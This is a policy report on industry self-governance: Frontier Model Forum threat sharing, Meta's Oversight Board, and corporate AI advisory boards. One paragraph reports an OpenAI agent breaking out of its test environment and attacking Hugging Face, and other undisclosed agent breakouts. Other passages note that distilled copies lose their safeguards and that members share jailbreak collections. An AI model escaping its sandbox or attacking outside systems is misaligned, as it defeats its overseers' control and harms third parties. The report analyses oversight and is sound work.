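In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. The FMF's members object to "adversarial" distillation, in which an outsider copies a model in breach of the provider's terms of service.

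Sharing information would help AI companies stop copiers. For example, a copier that wants three million answers could divide the work among three companies, using 10,000 accounts at each. Each account would ask only 100 questions, which looks like ordinary use. If the companies compared payment details and internet addresses, they might notice that the same people were behind all 30,000 accounts. A copier that one company blocks can also move to another, so each company benefits when the others improve their defences.

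Meserole argues that distillation is a safety risk because it transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so the copy may help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. If the copier releases its model openly, anyone can use it that way. He also argues that foreign rivals can use distillation to speed up their AI development and that state-linked hackers can use the resulting models against the United States.

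The argument is sound, but it applies mainly to dangerous abilities. If a model copies Claude's skill at summarising contracts, Anthropic loses customers but no one is put in danger. The Bloomberg report describes companies enforcing their terms of service against competitors, which suggests that they care about both kinds of copying. The exchange probably serves both safety and commerce, and the commercial benefit helps explain why three competitors were willing to take part.

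A developer that reports someone copying its model reveals no weakness in its safeguards, and it gains if its rivals block the copier too. It would therefore share this information even if nobody could enforce the agreement. Such reports are weak evidence that members will share embarrassing discoveries, such as their own flaws.

### What the law allows

Competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and the risk depends on what they exchange. A list of hackers' internet addresses is unlikely to harm customers. Release dates, prices and plans for future models are much more sensitive, because companies could use them to avoid competing. If two developers agreed to delay their new models until both had fixed a jailbreak, they would be restricting what customers could buy, even if for a good reason. A joint decision to cut off a foreign rival could look like a boycott.

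The FMF says that its procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law, but its members would clearly like more certainty. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The antitrust waiver that AI developers requested in 2026 is another sign of their concern. Export controls matter because AI companies employ many foreign nationals and, as Herrera and Nolan explain, the government treats giving a controlled AI model to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States.

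The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from antitrust liability and from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing threat information, and it exempts what they share from public disclosure rules, according to Legis1. It applies to "cyber threat indicators", such as the address from which an attack came, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks it.

The Act probably covers only part of what the FMF's members exchange. Information about hackers trying to steal a model fits well, and a jailbreak that helps someone break into computers might count too. But the FMF's agreement also explicitly covers findings such as a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen, which has little to do with computer security.

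Companies can't be sure how long the protection will last either. The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress renewed it in November 2025, after a gap of about six weeks, and again in February 2026. The February law was retroactive, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but companies could not have relied on that when deciding whether to share information during a gap. A further extension runs only until 11 December 2026.

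The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI to it. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on its version of the bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. If the Act lapses, private companies' ability to exchange threat information "may collapse", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. That would be an extreme outcome, since American companies were sharing such information long before 2015, but cautious lawyers would still probably advise their companies to share less.

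### The banks' sharing centre

Banks, insurers and other financial firms share this kind of information through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which is funded by its members. If a bank's employees receive emails that carry malicious software and appear to come from their own IT department, the bank can send FS-ISAC the sender's address and a hash of the attachment. FS-ISAC can pass these on without naming the bank, and other members can block the same emails before their employees open them.

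The 2015 Act makes this easier for the bank's lawyers to approve because it protects the bank if a customer sues over the sharing or someone alleges that the banks are colluding. The Act also resolves doubts about whether companies may take part in such centres, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Approves Short Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

AI developers would find parts of this arrangement hard to copy. FS-ISAC has a large membership, and many banks receive the same malicious emails, so a member can send a warning without revealing its identity. The FMF has six members, and a jailbreak often works best on one company's model, so the other members could usually guess which company sent the warning.

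Legal protection can also disappear when officials redesign a programme. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced a council in which critical infrastructure companies discussed threats with the government. The old council protected participants from liability, but the charter of its successor, ANCHOR-CI, omits that protection, according to *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, published by Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly.

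### The proposed AI-ISAC and its rivals

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI security, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the White House's cyber office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. In February 2026 a senior official, Nick Andersen, described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

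The government has moved faster on a related problem, which is that AI models now find flaws in ordinary software more quickly than companies can fix them. Several organisations may also waste effort on the same flaw. A June 2026 executive order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaw reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute repairs. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily, but questions about liability and confidentiality remain open, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle does not replace the proposed AI-ISAC, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software rather than flaws in AI models.

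Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on existing relationships is faster. The AI-ISAC has made little progress in more than a year, which supports his argument. But he also runs one of the existing channels, and a government-backed centre could admit companies that the FMF leaves out.

In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by Nvidia, proposed another competitor, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which no single vendor could control the findings, and any organisation affected by an incident would receive timely notice. SAFE, which is still a proposal, would also cover open models.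 Keeping a dangerous technique secret may be much harder for a body with 120 members than for one with six.

### The record so far

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that a student and an attacker might both ask. In May it said that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

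These claims are plausible, but the FMF gives no examples that an outsider could check. It has not published the agreement or the number of warnings members have sent. It has announced no penalty for a member that stays silent, and since the agreement is voluntary, there may not be one. A company could therefore receive warnings without sending any and still be listed as a member. In such a small group, the other five might notice and stop sharing with it, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

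Accidents in 2026 show why information sharing matters. That summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Model autonomy is one of the FMF's capabilities of concern, so members could have warned one another privately much earlier. Any warnings they did share may have prevented other accidents, but the channel failed at its purpose if they shared none.

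In its May brief, the FMF defends confidentiality by distinguishing information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and voluntary, and it includes early signs of trouble that may turn out to be nothing. Reporting means formally notifying an authority about a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The FMF argues that companies would tell one another less if they had to report whatever they shared to a regulator. In slides for a government workshop two days later, the FMF stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

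Anthropic's experience in June strengthens this argument, since a jailbreak that the company considered minor led to the loss of its two newest models. Some of the material is also dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, for example, should not appear in a public report, at least until every affected company has fixed its models.

But the argument depends on a working system for reporting incidents to the authorities, and the United States was still developing national standards for one in November 2026. The argument also justifies secrecy only about what members share. The FMF could publish the text of the agreement without helping an attacker. It could also publish the total number of warnings, the typical delay before a member sent one, and the percentage that led another company to change its model. GIFCT publishes similar totals, and its members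 handle sensitive material too. Group-wide totals would not single out a company for admitting more flaws than its competitors.

The FMF said in the May brief that it aimed to publish more updates and lessons from the channel "over the coming months". Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists nothing newer than that brief.

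## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds, rules on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and recommends policy changes to the company. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, amid anger over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board picked its first cases in October 2020.

### The trust and its trustees

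In October 2019 Meta set up a Delaware trust, an arrangement in which trustees hold money for a stated purpose. The trust owns a limited liability company that signs contracts with the Board's members, pays them and hires the Board's staff, so Meta does not employ the members. Most trusts benefit particular people or a charity, but Delaware also allows trusts for other purposes. According to Business Law Today (2019), these can last indefinitely and divide duties flexibly among their trustees.

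A financial institution looks after the trust's money, and six individual trustees make most of the other decisions. They include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* page. The trustees have no say in the Board's rulings, but they appoint its members and, together with its co-chairs, approve its budget.

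Meta chooses these trustees and names their chair. Under the trust agreement of the Oversight Board (2025), a trustee serves a first term of two years and later terms of three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. It can therefore dismiss a long-serving trustee during 18 months out of every 36. The total was 12 months until December 2025, when an amendment extended the period after renewal from six months to twelve.

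The Board's charter sets out its powers, and its bylaws set out its procedures. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that defines which content the Board may review, a power that Klonick noted in the original version. It needs the trustees' consent to do so, and it also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Board's members to take away a power it has already granted.

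### Choosing and removing members

Facebook and the first co-chairs jointly recruited the original members. Under the current bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members finds candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject each one within 30 days. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in all.

These bylaws give Meta no part in the process. But Meta had "an active role in the screening and selection" as recently as April 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024). It is unclear whether that role has ended in practice.

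The trustees can remove a member mid-term only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a ruling. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) explains that people the company consulted worried that it would hold this power itself, so the final charter gave it to the trust. The bylaws also require the limited company's managers to get the trustees' consent for a removal. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the managers who decide on removals are the same six people as the trustees.

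Members are still much better protected from Meta than the trustees are. Meta cannot dismiss a member it dislikes. It would have to replace trustees as their terms allowed and hope the new ones appointed friendlier members, which would take years and be hard to hide.

### From an appeal to a ruling

Suppose Instagram removes a user's photograph. She first appeals to Meta. If Meta upholds the removal, it gives her a reference number, which she can use to appeal on the Board's website. There she explains why she thinks Meta was wrong and chooses whether the Board may identify her. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can appeal in the same way.

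Staff sort the appeals, and a committee of members picks a few that are important or could set a precedent. If Meta looks at the photograph again and admits a mistake, the Board may issue a short summary decision. Otherwise, staff assign the case to a panel of five members, including at least one from the region the case mainly affects. The panel receives the user's statement, the history of the post and Meta's reasons for removing it. It can question Meta and consult outside experts.

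Meta may refuse to answer if it decides the panel does not reasonably need the information, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons. Meta therefore controls some of what the panel sees when reviewing it.

The panel deliberates in private, and every member must vote. It then drafts a ruling, including any dissent, and sends it to the whole Board, which can order a new panel to reconsider the case. The Board publishes the final ruling without naming the panel's members.

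| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The user appeals to the Board after Meta's final decision | 15 days |
| The committee decides whether to take the case | 90 days |
| The panel and the Board reach a ruling | 90 days (a target) |
| Meta carries out the ruling | 7 days |

These periods add up to 202 days, not counting the user's first appeal to Meta. The Board also has an expedited process with a 30-day limit, but can use it only if Meta asks or consents.

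Real cases can take longer. In November 2025 an Indian news organisation posted a video on Facebook of a woman confronting a man who had allegedly tried to grope her on a bus. Meta removed it under its rules against sexual exploitation. After the Board stepped in, Meta restored the video with a warning screen and an age restriction. In August 2026, about nine months after the video first appeared, the Board published its ruling that Meta had been wrong to remove the post, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*.

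### What Meta has to do

The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. In September 2026 it considered an AI-generated video that imitated a Scottish politician's face and voice to fabricate remarks about refugees. Meta had left the video up, partly because none of the outside organisations it trusts to report harmful content had flagged it. The Board ruled that the video broke Meta's rules on hate speech, and Meta agreed to take it down, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

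An Oversight Board ruling covers only the post under review. Meta must check for identical copies in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. It may also decline to carry out a ruling if doing so could break the law.

The Board's advice on how Meta should handle such videos in future is a recommendation. In the same set of cases, the Board proposed that Meta use signs of AI manipulation to decide which user reports to examine first. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to such recommendations, and it may reject them.

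Meta can carry out a ruling on one video at almost no cost, but changing how it ranks millions of reports may require engineers, moderators and money.

### The money

Facebook put an initial $130 million into the trust in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Its later contributions have been much smaller. It added $30 million in 2024 to fund the Board through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). In May 2026 Meta committed another $13 million to fund it through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, which cited Reuters.

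In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, welcomed the money but did not give the amount. He said Meta had promised to keep referring difficult cases and answering the Board's questions.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and had told members that it might stop funding it after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board while moving safety work from people to automated systems and looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure.

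Meta cannot take back money it has put into the irrevocable trust, even by closing the Board, although it may swap the trust's assets for others that the trustees agree are worth the same. If the trustees conclude that the Board can no longer do its job, any remaining assets go to organisations that protect free expression.

The trust agreement does not require Meta to contribute more money, except for certain insurance premiums if the trust can't cover them. The trustees may recommend a new contribution, and Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". The cuts that Platformer reported presumably affect new contributions.

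The trust protects the Board less as its money runs down. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the trust holds $60 million and the Board spends $20 million a year. If a ruling angers Meta's leaders, the Board can keep operating for three years, by which time they may have calmed down or been replaced. Two years later, with $20 million left, the Board has the same legal independence but will soon need another contribution. Members who then rule against Meta keep their seats, but they may worry about whether the Board can pay its staff the following year.

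An irrevocable trust therefore protects a board best just after a large contribution. Meta has instead added smaller sums every couple of years, which has left the Board less protected more of the time. Under the bylaws, Meta also uses the trust's annual reports on the Board's effectiveness to decide how much to give next, so the Board's funding depends partly on how Meta judges its performance.

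### Half a million appeals

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. It issued 65 decisions that year, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one were summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted its mistake. The other 34 were full rulings, or about one for every 16,400 appeals. These ratios are approximate because one decision can cover several posts and some cases carry over from one year to the next.

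A user with a good case therefore has almost no chance of a ruling. If Meta had been wrong in a tenth of appeals, about 56,000 people would have had a justified complaint in 2024, and the Board would have ruled on roughly one in 860 of their cases.

The Board chooses cases for their wider importance and hopes that its recommendations will help other users. This can work well when a single error affects many people. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its systems automatically remove any new copy. In 2022 the Board found that a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. As with a mistaken entry in GIFCT's database, the error affected everyone who posted the picture. Restoring one user's cartoon would have done far less than the steps Meta has since taken, which were to set up a team to manage the banks and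 a mechanism that helps it notice when one is catching a lot of permitted material.

### Who decides what counts as "implemented"

The Board had issued 317 recommendations by August 2025. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's December 2025 report on its first five years, says that Meta had implemented 75 percent of them. The press often cites this figure, but the Board and Meta have published several others that measure different things.

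| Source of the figure | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, for the end of 2024 | 292 | 80% | Those Meta has committed to implementing or is still assessing |
| Oversight Board, August 2025 | 317 | 74% | Those implemented or in progress, and those Meta reports as work it already does |
| Oversight Board, December 2025 | More than 300 | 75% | Those "implemented" |
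| Oversight Board home page, July 2026 | More than 250 | 60% | Those implemented or in progress |

Meta's count is the loosest, since a company can assess a recommendation for years without adopting it. The home page is probably out of date. The Board's figure of 74 percent is the most informative because it comes with a definition. It represents about 235 recommendations, including some that Meta has not finished implementing and some that Meta said it was already following when the Board made them. The 75 percent figure that the Board published four months later very likely uses the same categories. If so, "implemented" overstates what Meta has done.

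The Board's own data team makes these assessments. It asks Meta for proof and publishes its conclusions, which is better than accepting Meta's word. But the team works for the Board, which wrote the recommendations and wants to show that they matter. The team also depends on Meta for much of the evidence. The percentages give the same weight to a clearer sentence in Meta's rules as to a change that affects millions of people.

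Figures for individual changes are more useful. In early 2025, at the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor offence by completing a short educational exercise. Over three months, nearly 3 million people started the exercise and more than 80 percent of them finished it. Without the Board, these users would probably have received a penalty.

Other results are harder to attribute. Meta once removed more posts over the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", than over any other word. It relaxed the rule after the Board objected. The Board's data team then compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 and, among posts with over 50,000 views, found 19.5 percent more daily posts containing the word in the later period. The comparison had no control group, and how often people use the word depends heavily on the news from Gaza,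 Lebanon and elsewhere, so the new rule may explain only part of the increase.

Meta has also ignored some advice about its own accuracy. After moderators wrongly removed posts about abortion in the United States, the Board asked Meta to regularly publish the data it uses to check how well it enforces its rules on violent speech. Meta had not provided the data by the time of the five-year report, so outsiders could not tell whether the removals were isolated mistakes.

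Independent scholars credit the Board with more than its critics expected. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) concludes that it has achieved meaningful independence, exposed processes that were otherwise completely opaque and brought about real reforms, but she is much less convinced by its claim to legitimacy. Her earlier study of the members' first three years, *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, observed that the Board has power over Meta only for as long as Meta permits it. In *The Governance, Legitimacy and Efficacy of Facebook's Oversight Board*, Ang and Haristya (2024) distinguish the Board's self-regulation by one company from self-regulation by an industry. If Meta left, no competitor would be harmed or in a position to object.

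### The suspension of Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and then referred the case to the Board. In May the Board upheld the suspension but not its indefinite length, and gave Facebook six months to decide on a proportionate penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump return in early 2023.

Many people had expected the Board to decide whether Trump could come back. The Daily Beast's *Believe Me, Mark Zuckerberg Isn’t Going to Police Himself* complained that it had "punted back to Facebook". The complaint has some merit, since Facebook had asked for a decision partly to be rid of the problem. But a court that finds a punishment has no basis in the rules does not usually devise a replacement. By returning the case, the Board made Facebook choose a penalty and defend it publicly.

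The more lasting result came from the Board's recommendation that Facebook write a policy for crises, so that it would not have to improvise the next time. Meta introduced one in August 2022, 15 months after the ruling. It sets criteria for declaring a crisis and gives moderators additional tools during one. The Board later reviewed posts about riots in Britain and the conflict in Syria and called for Meta to activate the policy more responsively.

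### Cross-check

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives posts from prominent users extra review before the company removes them, to avoid embarrassing mistakes such as deleting a head of government's speech. The Board's five-year report credits a whistleblower with revealing the programme. If the Board had had good access to Meta's systems, it would not have needed a whistleblower to learn that the company treated its most powerful users differently.

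After the revelation, the Board examined the programme in detail and published much that the public had not known. Posts from prominent users stayed online while awaiting extra review, sometimes for weeks or months. A threat or a non-consensual intimate image does most of its damage in the first few days, so the delay largely defeated the purpose of removing it. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement.

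The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta changed how it draws up and audits the list of protected users and worked on the backlog of reviews. Meta told the Board that 90 percent of the reviews it opened in the first half of 2023 were resolved in 96 percent less time than in the second half of 2022, equivalent to cutting a 25-day review to one day. This is probably the Board's most impressive measured result, though the figure comes from Meta and leaves out a tenth of the reviews. If those were the slowest, some of the worst delays may have continued.

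In October 2026 cross-check failed in the opposite way, by leaving out accounts it should have covered. On the day of nationwide "No Kings" protests against President Trump, Meta's automated systems took down accounts belonging to the organisers. Meta apologised and blamed a technical error. The Board replied that the accounts should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the mistake, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Meta had revised its cross-check list three years earlier, but weeks before an election the list still lacked some of the country's most visible political accounts.

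The Board commented within three days, which shows that it can act quickly. But its public statement was not binding, and Meta had already restored the accounts.

The same statement criticised Meta's conduct in Brazil, where errors had affected the accounts and advertisements of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The Board had already identified this weakness after a Brazilian case in 2023, when it asked Meta for a framework to measure how well it handles elections. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Board found "recurrent enforcement failures" in both countries. Brazil's electoral court, meanwhile, gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally, and could fine the company daily.

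### The January 2025 policy changes

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's use of independent fact-checkers in the United States. He replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to one another's posts. Meta also loosened its rules on what people may say about subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

These decisions affected far more posts than all of the Board's rulings combined, and the Board had no power to stop them. Meta may ask the Board for advice on a policy, but the bylaws don't require it to ask before changing one. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group that formed because its founders expected the official Board to be powerless, called on the official Board's members to "resign en masse", according to Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025). The group's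 spokesman said Meta had sidelined and ignored those members.

The members stayed, and in April they publicly rebuked Meta for acting "hastily" and recommended that it study how well the new system worked, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) recounted. Meta, which funds them, did not bring back the fact-checkers.

In November 2025, Meta asked the Board for advice on introducing Community Notes in other countries. The Board replied in March 2026 that Meta should leave out, or be very cautious about, countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts, approaching elections or a history of organised disinformation. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board also doubted that the system could serve as Meta's main defence against false information. Notes appear late, few of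 them reach users, and a post that receives one does not lose any audience.

The Board did not tell Meta to halt the expansion. Its advice may still have mattered more than its rebuke the previous April, because Meta had not yet acted outside the United States and could follow the advice without publicly reversing itself. However, Meta had already decided to replace fact-checkers with users, and it did not ask the Board about that decision.

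### Criticisms and the Board's replies

Critics have complained from the start that the Board's remit is too narrow. It can't review private messages, WhatsApp posts or Facebook Marketplace listings, among other things, and its binding decisions cover only whether a post stays up. Meta's decisions about which posts to promote usually have more effect on what people see. The remit has grown a little. In the second half of 2025, the Board agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables entire accounts (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). But Meta controls much of this growth, and it can also withdraw its requests to the Board. In 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on content about the war in Ukraine, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* presented the episode as damaging to both Meta and the Board.

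The Board responds that its influence extends well beyond its binding rulings. Many of the changes described above support this, but Meta made them voluntarily, and they tend to be ones it could adopt without giving up revenue or reversing a decision by its chief executive.

A related complaint is that the Board is too small and too slow. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told the news agency AFP that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster". By comparison, Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes with platforms under European Union law, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so Meta's overall error rate is lower. Still, a great many of the half million people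 who appeal to the Board each year probably deserve a response and don't get one.

No panel of part-time experts could answer every appeal, and the Board does not claim that it can. It works more like a supreme court, correcting a few cases to improve how the rest are decided. That model relies on lower courts to follow its reasoning. Meta fills that role and decides how far each ruling extends to similar posts.

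The Board's dependence on a single funder is the hardest problem to fix. In its five-year report, the Board cites its members' fixed terms and the money that Meta can't withdraw as evidence of its independence. Its conduct supports that claim: it criticised Meta harshly in April 2025 and again in October 2026, only months after the company had cut its funding. But a smaller budget means fewer staff to prepare cases and check Meta's claims, so Meta can weaken the Board without influencing its votes.

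The Board has been fairly frank about these limits. It acknowledged that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and wrote of "moments when hoped-for impact did not materialise" (quoted in Geo News, *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*).

Funding from other sources would make the Board less dependent on Meta. The Board's *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* urged every platform to accept some form of outside review, and some Board members would also like to advise AI developers. By the end of 2025, no other social media company had signed up. Platformer reported that one option under discussion in 2026 was to break with Meta and have the trust create a new organisation to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's stated purpose is broad enough to allow this, but under the trust agreement the trustees need Meta's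 consent to form a new company or move money to another trust.

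## Advisory boards at DeepMind Health, Google and Axon

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, and a trust holds the board's money. The boards that advised DeepMind Health, Google and Axon had neither the power to overrule the company nor a trust. DeepMind Health's review panel ended when Google absorbed the unit. Google cancelled its own AI council after nine days. At Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, nine of the twelve ethics board members resigned in protest.

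### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

In February 2016, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health division and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose them himself. He wanted people who would "yell at us". The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair.

DeepMind Health's reviewers had unusually generous terms. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), its members signed no non-disclosure agreement, could speak to the press at any time and set their own agenda. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and agreed to pay more when they spent £59,315 in the first year. The reviewers were unpaid. They only had to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents.

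The panel hired a security firm, First Base, which spent two weeks examining DeepMind's software and data centre and found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity. The panel then published the firm's reports. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would accept a similar audit. It told him it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

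The panel's hardest question concerned a transfer of patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. In October and November 2015, the trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, so that DeepMind could test Streams, an app it was building to alert doctors and nurses to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. The panel did not exist yet, so it could judge the transfer only in retrospect.

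The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion, and DeepMind gave the lawyers its unredacted documents. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor", which handles information on someone else's instructions, and that the hospital, as the "data controller", bore the legal responsibility. They found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contract or breached confidence. The reviewers therefore treated any breach of data protection law as a matter for the hospital and declined to comment further.

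The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because it had not adequately told patients how it would use their data (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). The panel's report came out two days later. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the report answered "none of the obvious questions".

That is a little harsh, since the regulator's ruling was consistent with the panel's legal advice. But the panel had mostly asked whether DeepMind broke the law, and many patients would have wanted to know whether the company should have accepted so many records just to test an app. The panel's stated concern about the data arrangement was a "lack of clarity" in the original agreement, which the parties had already replaced. DeepMind criticized itself more strongly, admitting that it had underestimated the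 rules around patient data and had failed to treat itself as accountable to patients and the public.

DeepMind Health's reviewers had good access, but Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that they seemed unsure, at their own press briefing, how the company applied AI to medical records.

The panel had more success with practical improvements. Its consultants criticised a button in Streams that asked clinicians whether they would see a patient, because a yes or no answer could be ambiguous. DeepMind replaced the button with three clearer options. It also published its contracts with new hospitals and greatly expanded its work with patients. The panel could not have forced any of these changes, but DeepMind had little reason to resist them.

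In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would stop Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, from ordering DeepMind Health to break its promises. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

The same report set out new terms for the panel, which had three newly appointed reviewers. Each reviewer would receive £6,157 a year, which for nine people comes to more than the panel's original budget. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and the panel would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. Pay made the work more sustainable, but the other changes gave DeepMind more influence over its reviewers.

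On 13 November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team was joining Google. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel, whose members had not served for long. DeepMind kept the research work, and Huppert writes that neither successor adopted a similar form of oversight.

Huppert also describes an unexpected drawback of refusing confidentiality agreements. DeepMind Health could tell the reviewers about its own affairs, but nobody could tell them about confidential plans at Alphabet. They could inspect the code and the contracts, but they probably could not learn in advance of the reorganisation that would close their panel. They had no power to stop it, and once the panel had closed they could not resign in protest. There is no sign that Google suffered any consequence beyond some criticism for ending the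 panel.

### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a privacy economist and a former US deputy secretary of state. Google had published a set of AI principles the previous year, after a backlash over Project Maven, a military contract. The council was meant to discuss hard cases under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions.

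The advisory council could not have stopped a product. 9to5Google (2019) described a separate council of Google's senior executives that handled "the most complex and difficult issues". Walker's announcement mentions no budget for the outside advisers and no right to see documents, so they would probably have seen only what Google chose to bring to the meetings.

Google's AI ethics council never met. Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, a group of employees published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*. Almost a thousand people signed that day, including academics and others in the industry, as MIT Technology Review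 reported in *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). KQED later reported in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that thousands of employees had objected. Another member had already quit, saying the council was not the right place for him to work on AI ethics.

On 4 April Google cancelled the whole council, saying that it could not "function as we wanted". The employees had asked Google to remove one person. Removing her would probably have started a row with conservatives, and keeping her meant continuing to fight with its own staff.

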